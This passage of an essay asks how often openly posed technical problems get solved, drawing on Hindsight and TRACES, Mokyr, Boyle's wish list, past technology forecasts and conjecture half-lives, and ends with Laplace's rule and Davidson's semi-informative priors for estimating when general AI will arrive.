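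The Hindsight teams also found engineers committing to designs before they knew enough to complete them. Development of the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft began after mistaken assurances that the necessary science and technology were already available. About 41 per cent of the events behind Lance, and about 60 per cent of those behind another missile, Minuteman II, happened after development had started. More than 85 per cent of all the technological events came after somebody working on an application had defined the problem.

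This lends some support to the posed-task argument, since it suggests that engineers who commit to a clearly defined problem can often find the missing knowledge along the way. But the teams studied only systems that worked and research that somebody had used. Bastress and colleagues also gathered no sample of failed projects, so neither study can show how many well-defined problems people tried and failed to solve.

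Supporters of basic research objected to Hindsight's result, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of that research in the United States, sponsored a reply. The reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping molecules in a frozen gas). It traces some of their origins back to the 1850s and classifies about 70 per cent of the events as non-mission research, which pursues knowledge without special regard to its use. It concludes that all five innovations originated in this research.

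### Why the two studies disagreed

The usual explanation is that Hindsight looked back only about 20 years, because it counted only work done since 1945. In TRACES, non-mission research (the science) was most common between 20 and 30 years before an innovation. A 20-year window would miss about 70 per cent of it, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented research (the engineering).

But the window cannot explain the whole difference. Of 100 typical TRACES events, 70 are non-mission, and we can treat the other 30 as mission-oriented. A 20-year window would keep 21 of the 70 (30 per cent) and about 19 of the 30 (62 per cent). Non-mission research would still make up roughly half of the remaining events, far more than 0.3 per cent.

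Much of the rest comes from what each study counted. The Hindsight teams looked for differences between a new system and its predecessor. If an old missile and its replacement both used radio, the teams didn't count the physics of radio waves, however much both missiles depended on it. The TRACES researchers followed the history of something new from as far back as they could until it first came into use, so they missed the years of engineering that improved it afterwards.

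The two studies also separated science from technology differently. Hindsight could class the development of a new material as technology, while TRACES could class similar work as non-mission research. Both studies gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted the same as a small improvement in rocket fuel. Each study's findings favored the kind of research that its sponsoring agency funded.

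The count also misses knowledge that is already in textbooks. Bastress and colleagues found that innovators usually didn't know which basic knowledge they had used or who had discovered it. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science could be valuable over 50 years or more, and thought it mostly reached engineers through established theories, handbooks and university courses. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering thought it hardly likely that people who didn't know wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids could have invented the transistor.

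The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks from the percentages. Engineers can improve an existing kind of machine for 20 years with very little new undirected science, but they may still have needed earlier undirected science to invent it.

### Following the citations

A later study, Jones and Ahmadpoor's *The Dual Frontier* (2017), used citations instead of experts' judgements. Patents have to cite earlier work, usually other patents but sometimes scientific papers. Jones and Ahmadpoor combined the citations in patents and papers into a single network and measured how far each patent was from science. As Clancy explains in *How useful is science*, a patent that cites a paper directly is at distance 1. A patent that cites no papers but cites a distance-1 patent is at distance 2, and so on.

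According to *Beyond Patents* in Issues in Science and Technology, 61 per cent of patents link back to a research paper in this way, and 80 per cent of papers that have been cited at least once link forward to a patent. Jones told Kellogg Insight that the interaction between inventions and science was much more widespread than he had expected. Jones and Ahmadpoor found that patents that cite papers directly, and the papers they cite, are more influential than others in their fields. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science are more novel, and more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless.

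These figures make it hard to argue that inventors mostly ignore science, but they don't show that the inventors needed it. Citations in a patent mainly mark what is legally new, so an inventor may cite a paper without having learned anything from it. At distance 3 or 4, the connection may be very loose. Citations can also understate how much an invention relies on science, because nobody cites Newton or Maxwell in a patent for an electric motor. And a cited paper may report a measurement or a new material without explaining it, so a citation can't show whether the inventor understood why the device worked.

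### Why improvement stalls without understanding

Mokyr (2001) argues in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* that understanding matters most when engineers are improving a technology whose first version already works. AGI might be many such improvements away from today's models.

Mokyr distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. A technique is a set of instructions for making or doing something, and its epistemic base is the knowledge of nature that the instructions rely on. Every technique has an epistemic base, but it can be very narrow. In the extreme case, which Mokyr calls a singleton technique, people know only that the technique works. He says people usually find such techniques by accident, because they lack the knowledge to work them out.

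Next, somebody tries to improve the technique. Without knowing why it works, they cannot tell which changes are worth trying. Suppose a recipe has twenty features that a cook could change, each in one way. There are 2²⁰ possible versions, or just over a million. A cook who knows that fifteen of the features make no difference has only 2⁵, or 32, to try.

The cook without this knowledge may find a few easy improvements, but each further gain takes more trials than the last, until hardly anyone thinks it worth the trouble. People also struggle to adapt the technique to new conditions. Nicolas Appert learned to preserve food in sealed containers in 1795 without knowing that he was killing bacteria. According to Mokyr, canners heated food far more than necessary, and it remained unappetising and unpopular until Pasteur's work. Doctors who knew only that cinchona bark worked against malaria gave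 it to patients with other fevers, which it did nothing for.

Vaccination fits the pattern closely. For almost ninety years after Jenner's experiment, doctors had no vaccine for any other human disease. Cowpox happened to be a mild relative of smallpox, and nobody knew how to find or make a mild relative of another disease. Once Pasteur understood that germs were responsible, he could weaken them deliberately, and by 1885 he had vaccines for anthrax in animals and rabies in people. Jenner's technique still saved a vast number of lives in the meantime, so a technique can be extremely useful even when limited understanding restricts what people can do next with it.

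The last step of the argument is that knowledge grows along with technique. Better understanding produces better machines, which lead to new questions and provide new instruments for answering them. Mokyr holds that this loop was too weak to sustain itself before 1750. Shipbuilding, firearms, textile machinery and pumps all had breakthroughs, but progress then gradually petered out. After about 1820, improvement accelerated instead.

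The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) announced that Mokyr would receive half of that year's prize "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". In the academy's summary, he argued that innovations can keep following one another only if people know that something works and have a scientific explanation of why. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) illustrates this with incomes in Sweden and Britain, which hardly grew between the early 14th and early 18th centuries, despite windmills and the printing press, but have grown by around 1.5 per cent a year over the past two centuries.

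The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and nobody can repeat it to test this explanation. Mokyr also gives other reasons for it, including Britain's supply of skilled craftsmen and a society more open to change, so growing scientific knowledge may not have been the only cause.

Mokyr's epistemic base also includes much more than scientific theory. Sailors widened it when they mapped the trade winds, as did engineers when they tabulated the strength of materials. Even a scaling law counts by this definition, although nobody can fully explain it. His argument implies that improvement will stall if people learn nothing more about why a technique works or when it fails, but not that they need a complete theory.

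### Would somebody else have invented it?

If inventions depend on knowledge that people might not discover, the posed-task argument looks weaker. Perhaps the steam engine and the computer were lucky cases, and other equally possible machines never appeared because nobody happened to discover the science behind them.

The traditional evidence against this is that people often make the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that even when only one person made a discovery, someone else would usually have made it otherwise. Scientists who learn that a rival has beaten them often abandon the work, and their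 near-discovery goes unrecorded.

A list of this kind has an obvious selection bias, because it includes the discoveries that several people made and leaves out those that nobody made. Mokyr has a further objection. He accepts that if James Watt had never lived, somebody else would probably have improved the steam engine. But Watt's rivals shared the same background knowledge, and their success does not show that this knowledge was bound to emerge. Let T be the invention of some technique and K the discovery of the knowledge behind it. Then:

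P(T) = P(T | K) × P(K) + P(T | not K) × P(not K)

Suppose that the invention is 90 per cent likely if people have the knowledge and 1 per cent likely if they don't, and that they had a 10 per cent chance of getting the knowledge. The overall probability of the invention is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 10 per cent. Five simultaneous inventors would be good evidence that the invention is likely once people have the knowledge, but we would learn nothing from them about P(K), the chance of getting the knowledge.

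Mokyr concludes from this that if the West had never existed, humanity would probably never have seen digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. One of his arguments is that a series of steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of ten steps in the growth of knowledge has a 95 per cent chance of happening, the chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

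In this calculation, people get only one attempt at each step. If they can try again in the next period whenever they fail, they have about a 98 per cent chance of completing the ten steps within twelve periods. Mokyr notes that such probabilities rise with the time allowed, but he sets this complication aside. It is central to the posed-task argument, in which people can take as much time as they need, provided they keep working and their chances of success do not fall too fast.

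Mokyr suggests that a full Mongol conquest of Europe after 1241, or a victory for the Counter-Reformation in the late 16th century, could have ended the inquiries that led to the Industrial Revolution. These examples are reasons to think that people might stop working on a problem, whereas the posed-task argument is about what happens if they continue. They are a better objection to the view that progress was inevitable.

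One of Mokyr's own examples supports the other side. Around 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that an electric current deflects a compass needle, which led to the electromagnetic telegraph. Mokyr thinks that without this discovery, people could have used telegraphs that detected a current by its chemical effects, which inventors were still trying to perfect in the 1840s. Without batteries, they could have extended the French network of signalling towers, which could send a simple signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, while a rider took two days. There were therefore at least three ways to send messages faster than a horse, and only one of them depended on Ørsted's discovery. A task with several possible solutions depends less on any one idea, although the substitute may be much worse.

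People already have much of the knowledge they need for AGI, even though Mokyr considers the discovery of such knowledge uncertain. Electricity, calculus and computers might never have appeared, but they did. The only remaining uncertainty is whether people will find any further ideas they need.

### Machines that prompted their own theory

Working machines can help people find those ideas. Carnot discovered the limit on the efficiency of steam engines while trying to understand the ones around him, and probably no one would have asked his question if there had been no engines. Pasteur's work on germs grew partly out of his studies of fermentation, which he took up in the 1850s after an alcohol manufacturer in Lille asked him why some of his vats were going sour. Ørsted needed the battery for his experiment, and Alessandro Volta had invented it about twenty years earlier without a correct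 theory of how it worked.

So theory can still follow when engineers build first. Mokyr agrees that technology gives scientists specific puzzles and the instruments to investigate them. Around 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, an amateur optician, used theoretical reasoning to combine microscope lenses, cutting the average image distortion from 19 per cent to 3 per cent. Mokyr thinks this was probably the crucial event behind the rapid discovery of disease-causing germs between 1880 and 1900.

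People may use a technique for a very long time before anyone understands why it works. Europeans had used cinchona bark against malaria for more than two hundred years when the French army doctor Alphonse Laveran saw the parasite that causes the disease in a patient's blood in 1880. He needed a good microscope and the germ theory to recognise what he was looking at, and neither had come from studying the bark. In 1897 Ronald Ross found the parasite in mosquitoes, which gave people a reason to fight malaria by draining the pools where mosquitoes breed.

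## How often have openly stated problems been solved, and how long did it take?

A fairer way to measure how often people solve the problems they set themselves is to take a list written before anyone knew the outcomes and follow every item on it. Counting famous successes such as steam engines, vaccines and lasers can't show how often people succeed, because nobody keeps a matching record of the failures.

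### Robert Boyle's wish list

The chemist Robert Boyle, a founder of the Royal Society, left a list of 24 things he hoped science would achieve. The Society's *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010) dates the list to the 1660s, but the archive's catalogue entry, *List of scientific projects/desiderata* in the Boyle Papers, dates it only to the late 17th century.

Here is every wish, shortened from the transcription by the Royal Society (2010), with its outcome. "As stated" means people have done what the wish describes. "Altered" means they have done part of it or something similar. "Open" means nobody has done it, but it would break no known law of nature. "Impossible" means the wish, as people of Boyle's time understood it, contradicts what scientists now know.

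| Wish | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prolong life | As stated | Life expectancy in England has more than doubled |
| Recover youth, or at least its marks, such as teeth and hair colour | Altered | Implants and dyes imitate the marks |
| Fly | As stated | Balloons flew in 1783 and aeroplanes in 1903 |
| Stay and work under water for a long time | As stated | Professional divers can live at pressure for weeks |
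| Cure wounds at a distance | Impossible | Healers of the time treated the weapon instead of the wound |
| Cure diseases at a distance, or by transplantation | Impossible | "Transplantation" meant passing the disease to an animal or plant |
| Attain gigantic size | Open | Nobody can safely turn people into giants |
| Emulate fish by practice alone | Altered | The best free divers hold their breath for over ten minutes |
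| Speed up growth from seed | As stated | Growers can raise six generations of wheat in a year |
| Transmute metals | Altered | Physicists can make gold from other metals, at enormous cost |
| Make glass malleable | Altered | Very thin glass bends, but nobody can hammer cold glass into shape |
| Transmute species | Altered | Geneticists move genes from one species to another |
| Find the alkahest (a universal solvent) and other solvents | Impossible | No liquid dissolves everything, though chemists have many lesser solvents |
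| Make parabolic and hyperbolic glasses | As stated | Telescope makers use both shapes |
| Make light, very hard armour | As stated | Ceramic plates stop rifle bullets |
| Find longitude reliably | As stated | John Harrison's watch did so in the 1760s |
| Use pendulums at sea and in watches | Altered | Springs and balance wheels did the job instead |
| Find drugs for mood, memory, pain and sleep | As stated | Doctors prescribe anaesthetics, antidepressants and sleeping pills |
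| Build a ship that sails in all winds, and one that cannot sink | Altered | Engines replaced sails, but ships still sink |
| Need much less sleep | Open | Stimulants only postpone sleep |
| Induce pleasant dreams | Open | No drug does so reliably |
| Gain great strength and agility | Altered | Steroids build muscle, with side effects |
| Make a perpetual light | Impossible | No lamp can burn for ever without a source of energy |
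| Make varnish that gives off scent when rubbed | As stated | Printers sell scratch-and-sniff coatings |

Of Boyle's 24 wishes, nine have been solved as stated, eight have been solved in altered form, three are still open and four are impossible. That is 38 per cent solved in about 350 years, or 71 per cent if the altered versions count.

Other people have scored the list more generously. The Royal Society's spokesman, Jonathan Ashmore, counted transplants among Boyle's hopes that have come true, but Boyle meant passing a disease to another animal, such as a dog, rather than replacing an organ. Last Word on Nothing's *An update for Robert Boyle* (2018) marks the pendulum wish "Done", although pendulum clocks never worked well on a rolling ship. Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist Wish List?* (2015) suggests radiotherapy as a cure at a distance and the electric bulb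 as something like a perpetual light. If we accept both, and remote surgery as a cure for wounds, the total rises to 20 out of 24, or 83 per cent.

A Taipei Times article (2023) called the list amazingly prescient, but it left out the failures. It quoted only five of the wishes and counted all five as fulfilled.

The historian Keller (2013) explains in *The “New World of Sciences”* that Boyle wanted to encourage researchers to work together on distant goals, and that he deliberately included several things commonly thought impossible. He was not trying to predict anything. Keller names six of these things: longitude, hyperbolic mirrors, the transmutation of metals, malleable glass, the alkahest and perpetual light. Common opinion was a poor guide to what was impossible, since by the scores above people have solved two of the six as stated and two in altered form, and only two really are impossible.

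Ferlier (2018), of the Royal Society, notes that Boyle largely copied his wishes from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who died in 1626, so some were already decades old. The list also missed a great deal. Hackaday's *A Little Bit Of Science History Repeating Itself* (2023) cites the historian Benjamin Breen's observation that it includes neither the steam engine nor the telegraph.

### Forecasts with a deadline

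A wish with no date can go unfulfilled for centuries without being proved wrong, but researchers can check forecasts that name a year.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became the best-known book of professional forecasting. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that a panel of eight people with scientific and industrial experience had judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. Each panelist rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (roughly, "what were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

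About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The panel gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. It gave its lowest marks to human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communications components were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could work out what people would soon be able to afford. Human hibernation had no such trend and needed a discovery that nobody had made.

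Muehlhauser (2016) checked Albright's review in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He put the overall figure at about 45 per cent and thought Albright's method reasonable enough that rescoring the list would add little. He also asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which might mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance of happening.

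Muehlhauser infers how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their 100 main forecasts from a second list, of 25 innovations they called less likely. They described these 25 as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they considered the main forecasts more likely than these, they must have given each of them more than an 83 per cent chance. On this reading, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts for their odds in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45 per cent was a good score for the time.

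Earlier forecasters did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change. Forecasters were worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself.

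These studies mostly measure whether something happened on time, but the posed-task argument sets no time limit. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) provides some evidence about late arrivals. Mullins's team collected forecasts that looked ahead ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, and searched for evidence of whether and when each event had occurred. A forecast that named a single year succeeded if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after that year, so a forecast made in 1970 about 1990 succeeded if the event came between 1984 and 1996.

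Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 152 (36 per cent) succeeded, compared with about 21 per cent expected from random guessing. Allowing more time helped a good deal, since 236 of the events (56 per cent) had happened by the time the team checked. Many of the forecasts concerned changes in populations or economies that nobody was trying to bring about, so they are only a rough guide to openly stated problems.

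Mullins also scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Of the 32 her team could verify, 12 (38 per cent) succeeded, which is close to the panel's verdict even though the methods were quite different. Across all the documents, forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those who collected expert opinions 16 per cent, which fits Albright's explanation.

### How long conjectures stay open

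The record is clearer in mathematics. A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved, so the problem is well defined, and mathematicians usually agree on when it has been solved.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term future of AI. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. Many were still open, so we know only the minimum time they will last, which is 70 years for a conjecture from 1950.

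Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, and so did AI Impacts:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of conjectures still open t years after they were posed. For each age up to t at which a conjecture was solved, nᵢ is the number of conjectures known to have stayed open until that age, and dᵢ is the number solved at that age. Π means that the terms for these ages are multiplied together.

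Suppose mathematicians solved one of four conjectures after 10 years and another after 50, and the other two are still open after 20 and 80 years. At 10 years, one of the four is solved, leaving 3/4 open. At 50 years, the calculation includes only two conjectures, because the 20-year-old one has not reached that age, and one of the two is solved. Multiplying 3/4 by 1/2 gives an estimate of about 38 per cent still open after 50 years. Someone who looked only at the two solved conjectures would conclude that every conjecture is solved within 50 years, after 30 on average.

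AI Impacts found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely:

S(t) = 2^(−t/117)

Half of the conjectures should still be open after 117 years, and a quarter after 234. On this curve, a conjecture has about a 6 per cent chance of being resolved in its first ten years and a 26 per cent chance in its first fifty.

The curve is also relevant to the fourth premise of the posed-task argument, that the chance of success must not fall too fast. On an exponential curve the chance stays constant, so a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday. This may be because two trends cancel out. Mathematicians probably solve the easier conjectures first, which leaves the harder ones, but there are also more mathematicians than there used to be, and they have better tools.

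Bergal names several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also remember a conjecture because it was especially hard, which would make it look too long. Very recent solutions may be over-represented, and there are few data points for the longest waits. The result applies to conjectures that became notable, and Bergal suggests using it for open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those resemble mathematical ones. (Tom Davidson has since used reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases, to estimate the chance of AGI.)

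Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a source similar to AI Impacts' and studied 144 conjectures, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. They could not reject a constant 1 per cent chance of solution each year, which gives an average wait of 100 years. The half-life is shorter because a few very long waits raise the average. It is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 years, well below AI Impacts' 117.

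Hisano and Sornette were testing an estimate in *New Scientist*, based on just 18 solved problems, that mathematicians had about an even chance of settling the P versus NP problem by 2024. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They put the chance at 41 per cent, and 2024 passed without a proof, though one miss at those odds proves little. They warned that they had too few data, and that the number of mathematicians varied too much, to draw a meaningful conclusion. They also suspected that many conjectures solved within a few years or decades never became famous enough to be recorded.

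All these figures are for mathematics done by people. In July 2026 an AI model resolved a conjecture that had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026), so open problems may now be getting solved faster.

### Longitude, flight and a race across the desert

Finding longitude at sea took the longest of three well-known successes. A navigator can find local time from the sun, and because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, the difference between local time and the time at a home port gives the ship's longitude. In 1530 the mathematician Gemma Frisius proposed carrying a clock set to the home port's time, but no clock of his day was accurate enough.

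In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea that was accurate to half a degree, or two minutes of time, at the end of a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent decades on the problem. In 1764 his watch was wrong by only 39.2 seconds, or about a sixth of a degree, after a voyage of 47 days. By then astronomers had nearly perfected a rival method based on the position of the moon, and navigators could use it from 1767.

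Powered flight took about a century from the first workable plan. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, whereas earlier inventors had mostly imitated flapping birds. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that developing a flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later, on 17 December. Their first flight lasted 12 seconds and their longest that day lasted 59.

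The quickest success came in a race for driverless cars. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. In March 2004 the best vehicle traveled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

The length of the wait depends heavily on when one starts counting. Harrison succeeded 50 years after Parliament's offer but 234 years after Frisius's proposal. DARPA's race took 19 months to win, but German engineers had already built a van that drove itself along an empty motorway in the 1980s. Crossing a desert was also only part of what people wanted from driverless cars, and Waymo did not open fully driverless taxis to the general public until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

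### Fusion, an HIV vaccine and the Fifth Generation

Fusion power would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is due to begin its main fusion experiments in 2039 and will not generate electricity.

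Fusion research has made real progress. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Newspapers correctly reported that the reaction had produced more energy than went in, but this counted only the energy in the laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity to make that light, so the fusion energy released was about 1 per cent of the energy used. A power company needs a plant that produces more electricity than it uses, and this result was a long way from that.

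The search for an HIV vaccine has the clearest record of failure. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. In 2026 doctors still have no HIV vaccine. A trial with 16,000 volunteers in Thailand reported 31 per cent fewer infections in 2009, but researchers stopped a follow-up in South Africa in 2020 because the vaccine was not preventing infections. Two more large trials failed in 2021 and 2023.

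Part of the reason is that HIV mutates very quickly and hides its genes inside the patient's own cells. Almost nobody's immune system clears the infection unaided, so vaccine designers have no natural cure to imitate, whereas aircraft builders had a working example in birds, as AI researchers do in the brain.

Yet people can now protect themselves from HIV in another way. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received twice-yearly injections of the drug lenacapavir caught the virus. American regulators approved the drug for prevention in 2025. It does much of what people wanted a vaccine to do, although it is not a vaccine, because it does not train the immune system and people must keep taking it.

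In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme costing more than 50 billion yen, to build computers that would reason, translate and hold conversations. Its engineers tried to do this by running logical rules on many processors at once. They built the processors, but the machines never came close to conversing like a person, and ordinary commercial computers soon caught up with the special hardware. The government wound the project down in the early 1990s.

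In 2026 anyone with a phone can talk to a machine that translates and reasons. Developers built these machines by training neural networks, and they owed little to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The project's own method failed, but the task it set was solved some thirty years after the deadline because people elsewhere kept working on it by other means. The problems of fusion and the vaccine may be solved in the same way, but we can't predict when from their history.

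### How hindsight inflates the record

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the cases we remember are not typical of all cases. A small calculation shows how strong it can be. Let p be the true share of tasks that people solve, and suppose that we are k times as likely to remember a solved task as an unsolved one. Then the share of solved tasks among those we remember is:

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

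If people solve 40 per cent of tasks, and we are four times as likely to remember a solved task as an unsolved one (k = 4), then 1.6 / 2.2, or 73 per cent, of the tasks we remember were solved. This value of k is made up, and nobody has measured the real one.

Researchers can introduce this bias unintentionally. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) used 61 conjectures proved since 1960. It left out conjectures that were still open, because they had no finishing date, and those that turned out to be false. That may suit a study of how fast successful work goes, but it leaves the sample with no failures.

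Changed goals also inflate the count of solved problems, usually without anyone announcing the change. On Boyle's list, more than half of the most generous score comes from reinterpreting the original goals. Someone who cares only about the benefit may be right to accept a substitute, as with lenacapavir, but should say that the goal has changed.

Lists of problems written in advance reduce selection bias. Their items were chosen before anyone knew which would be solved, so failures are counted, whereas a list of famous inventions would show a success rate of 100 per cent. By a rough estimate, between a third and a half of the tasks on these advance lists succeeded when judged strictly or by their deadline. With more time or looser standards, the rate rises to between 55 and 75 per cent.

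The correction for the choice of list is weaker. People rediscovered Boyle's list partly because it looked prescient. Keller describes another from 1660 by the French lawyer Jacques Le Royer, who claimed to have achieved perpetual motion, squared the circle and found the secret of longitude alone. Hardly anyone writes about how many of the items on his list have come true. If for every celebrated list there were a forgotten one with half its success rate, averaging the two would lower Boyle's 38 per cent to about 28.

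The 20th-century forecasts are less exposed to this problem. *The Year 2000* was famous long before anybody could check it, and Open Philanthropy chose the documents for Mullins's study for their rigour and relevance. But her team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts it considered clear enough to assess. The success rate for all 761 could therefore be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of the unverified forecasts came true on time, to 63 per cent, if all of them did.

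Boyle's four impossible wishes need separate treatment because the posed-task argument covers only possible tasks. People have solved 9 of the other 20 wishes as stated (45 per cent), or 17 if altered versions count. But we can exclude those four only because later scientists discovered why they could not work. In the 1660s, the same lists of impossible things included both the alkahest and finding the longitude.

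## What does the past record imply for the chance of general AI?

People have solved between a third and three-quarters of the problems on lists written in advance, depending on how strict the scoring is. But those figures mix easy problems with hard ones. Forecasting AGI also requires deciding how far seventy years without success should lower our expectations. The fourth premise of the posed-task argument, that the chance of success must not fall too fast, depends on the same question.

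### How fast is too fast?

Suppose the chance of success is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. Each figure is the chance for people who have failed in every earlier year. The chance that they are still failing after K years is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × K/(K + 1) = 1/(K + 1)

When the yearly chances of failure are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of having had no success is therefore 1 per cent after 99 years and 0.1 per cent after 999. It keeps falling towards zero, so success is certain in the long run, even though the chance of success in any given year shrinks to almost nothing.

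Now suppose the yearly chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of failing every time is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, in which each term has the form:

1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)(k + 1)/k²

Most of the factors cancel again, so the product of the terms from k = 2 to k = K is (K + 1)/(2K). This falls towards one half as K grows, so people who kept trying for ever would have only a 50% chance of succeeding.

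The difference is whether the yearly chances add up to a finite total. If no single year makes success certain, people are sure to succeed eventually if and only if the total is infinite. In the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the terms 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit. But 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.645.

To see why, write p₁, p₂ and so on for the yearly chances. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p):

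(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K) ≤ e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K))

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, so the chance of never succeeding is also zero. If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining chances add up to less than one, say 0.3. The chance of at least one later success is at most that total, so anyone who reaches that year without success has at least a 70 per cent chance of never succeeding.

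A laboratory with a fixed list of forty methods is in this position, because its chance of success falls to zero once all forty have failed. If new discoveries keep adding methods to the list, its chance may not fall.

A project that is certain to succeed eventually can still take a very long time. If the chance of success is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, half of all projects succeed in their first year, but the average wait is infinite because a few projects take so long.

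### Laplace's rule of succession

The series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 also follows from a well-known rule for predicting something that has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed that it has the same unknown chance p of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (n + 1)/(n + 2).

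Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the rule as adding two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, to the real ones. Without them, a record of only failures would imply that success was impossible.

For AGI, we count failed years instead of sunrises. After n failed years, we estimate the chance of success in the next year as 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 at the outset, then 1/3, then 1/4. The true chance p stays the same, but our estimate of it falls because each failure suggests that the problem is harder than we thought.

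Laplace's rule therefore implies that AGI will arrive eventually if work continues, because the rule starts by assuming there is no chance that p is exactly zero.

If we date the field from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, researchers had tried and failed to build general AI for 64 years by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance that they succeed in 2021, and about a 20 per cent chance that they succeed in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

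Those figures are hard to take seriously, because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth group a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting in two-year steps lowers the ten-year figure to 83 per cent, and counting in months raises it to 99 per cent.

### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but makes its hidden choices adjustable. (Its definition of AGI adds a condition on price: the programs must cost no more than a human doing the same work.) The user chooses four things:

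- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year or other unit of effort
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate
- the start date, before which failures do not count
- the trial, which is the unit of effort

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. With one virtual success, this amounts to imagining one success and N − 1 failures before the work begins. After n real failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing in each of the next m years is a product that cancels in the same way as before:

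(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … = (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m)

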